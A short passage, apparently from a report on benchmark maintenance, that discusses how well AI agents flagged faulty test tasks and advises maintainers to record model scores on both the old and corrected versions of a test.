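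People still have to decide which tasks to repair. The agents flagged 71% of the tasks that the maintainers later repaired, but only 57% of the flagged tasks were repaired. Because the process helped to choose the repairs, it might do worse on a benchmark that nobody has examined.

A maintainer with little time should first record the scores of the same models on both versions of the test. Most of the other fields can be reconstructed later from the old and new files, but nobody can run a model on the corrected test once its developer has withdrawn it.
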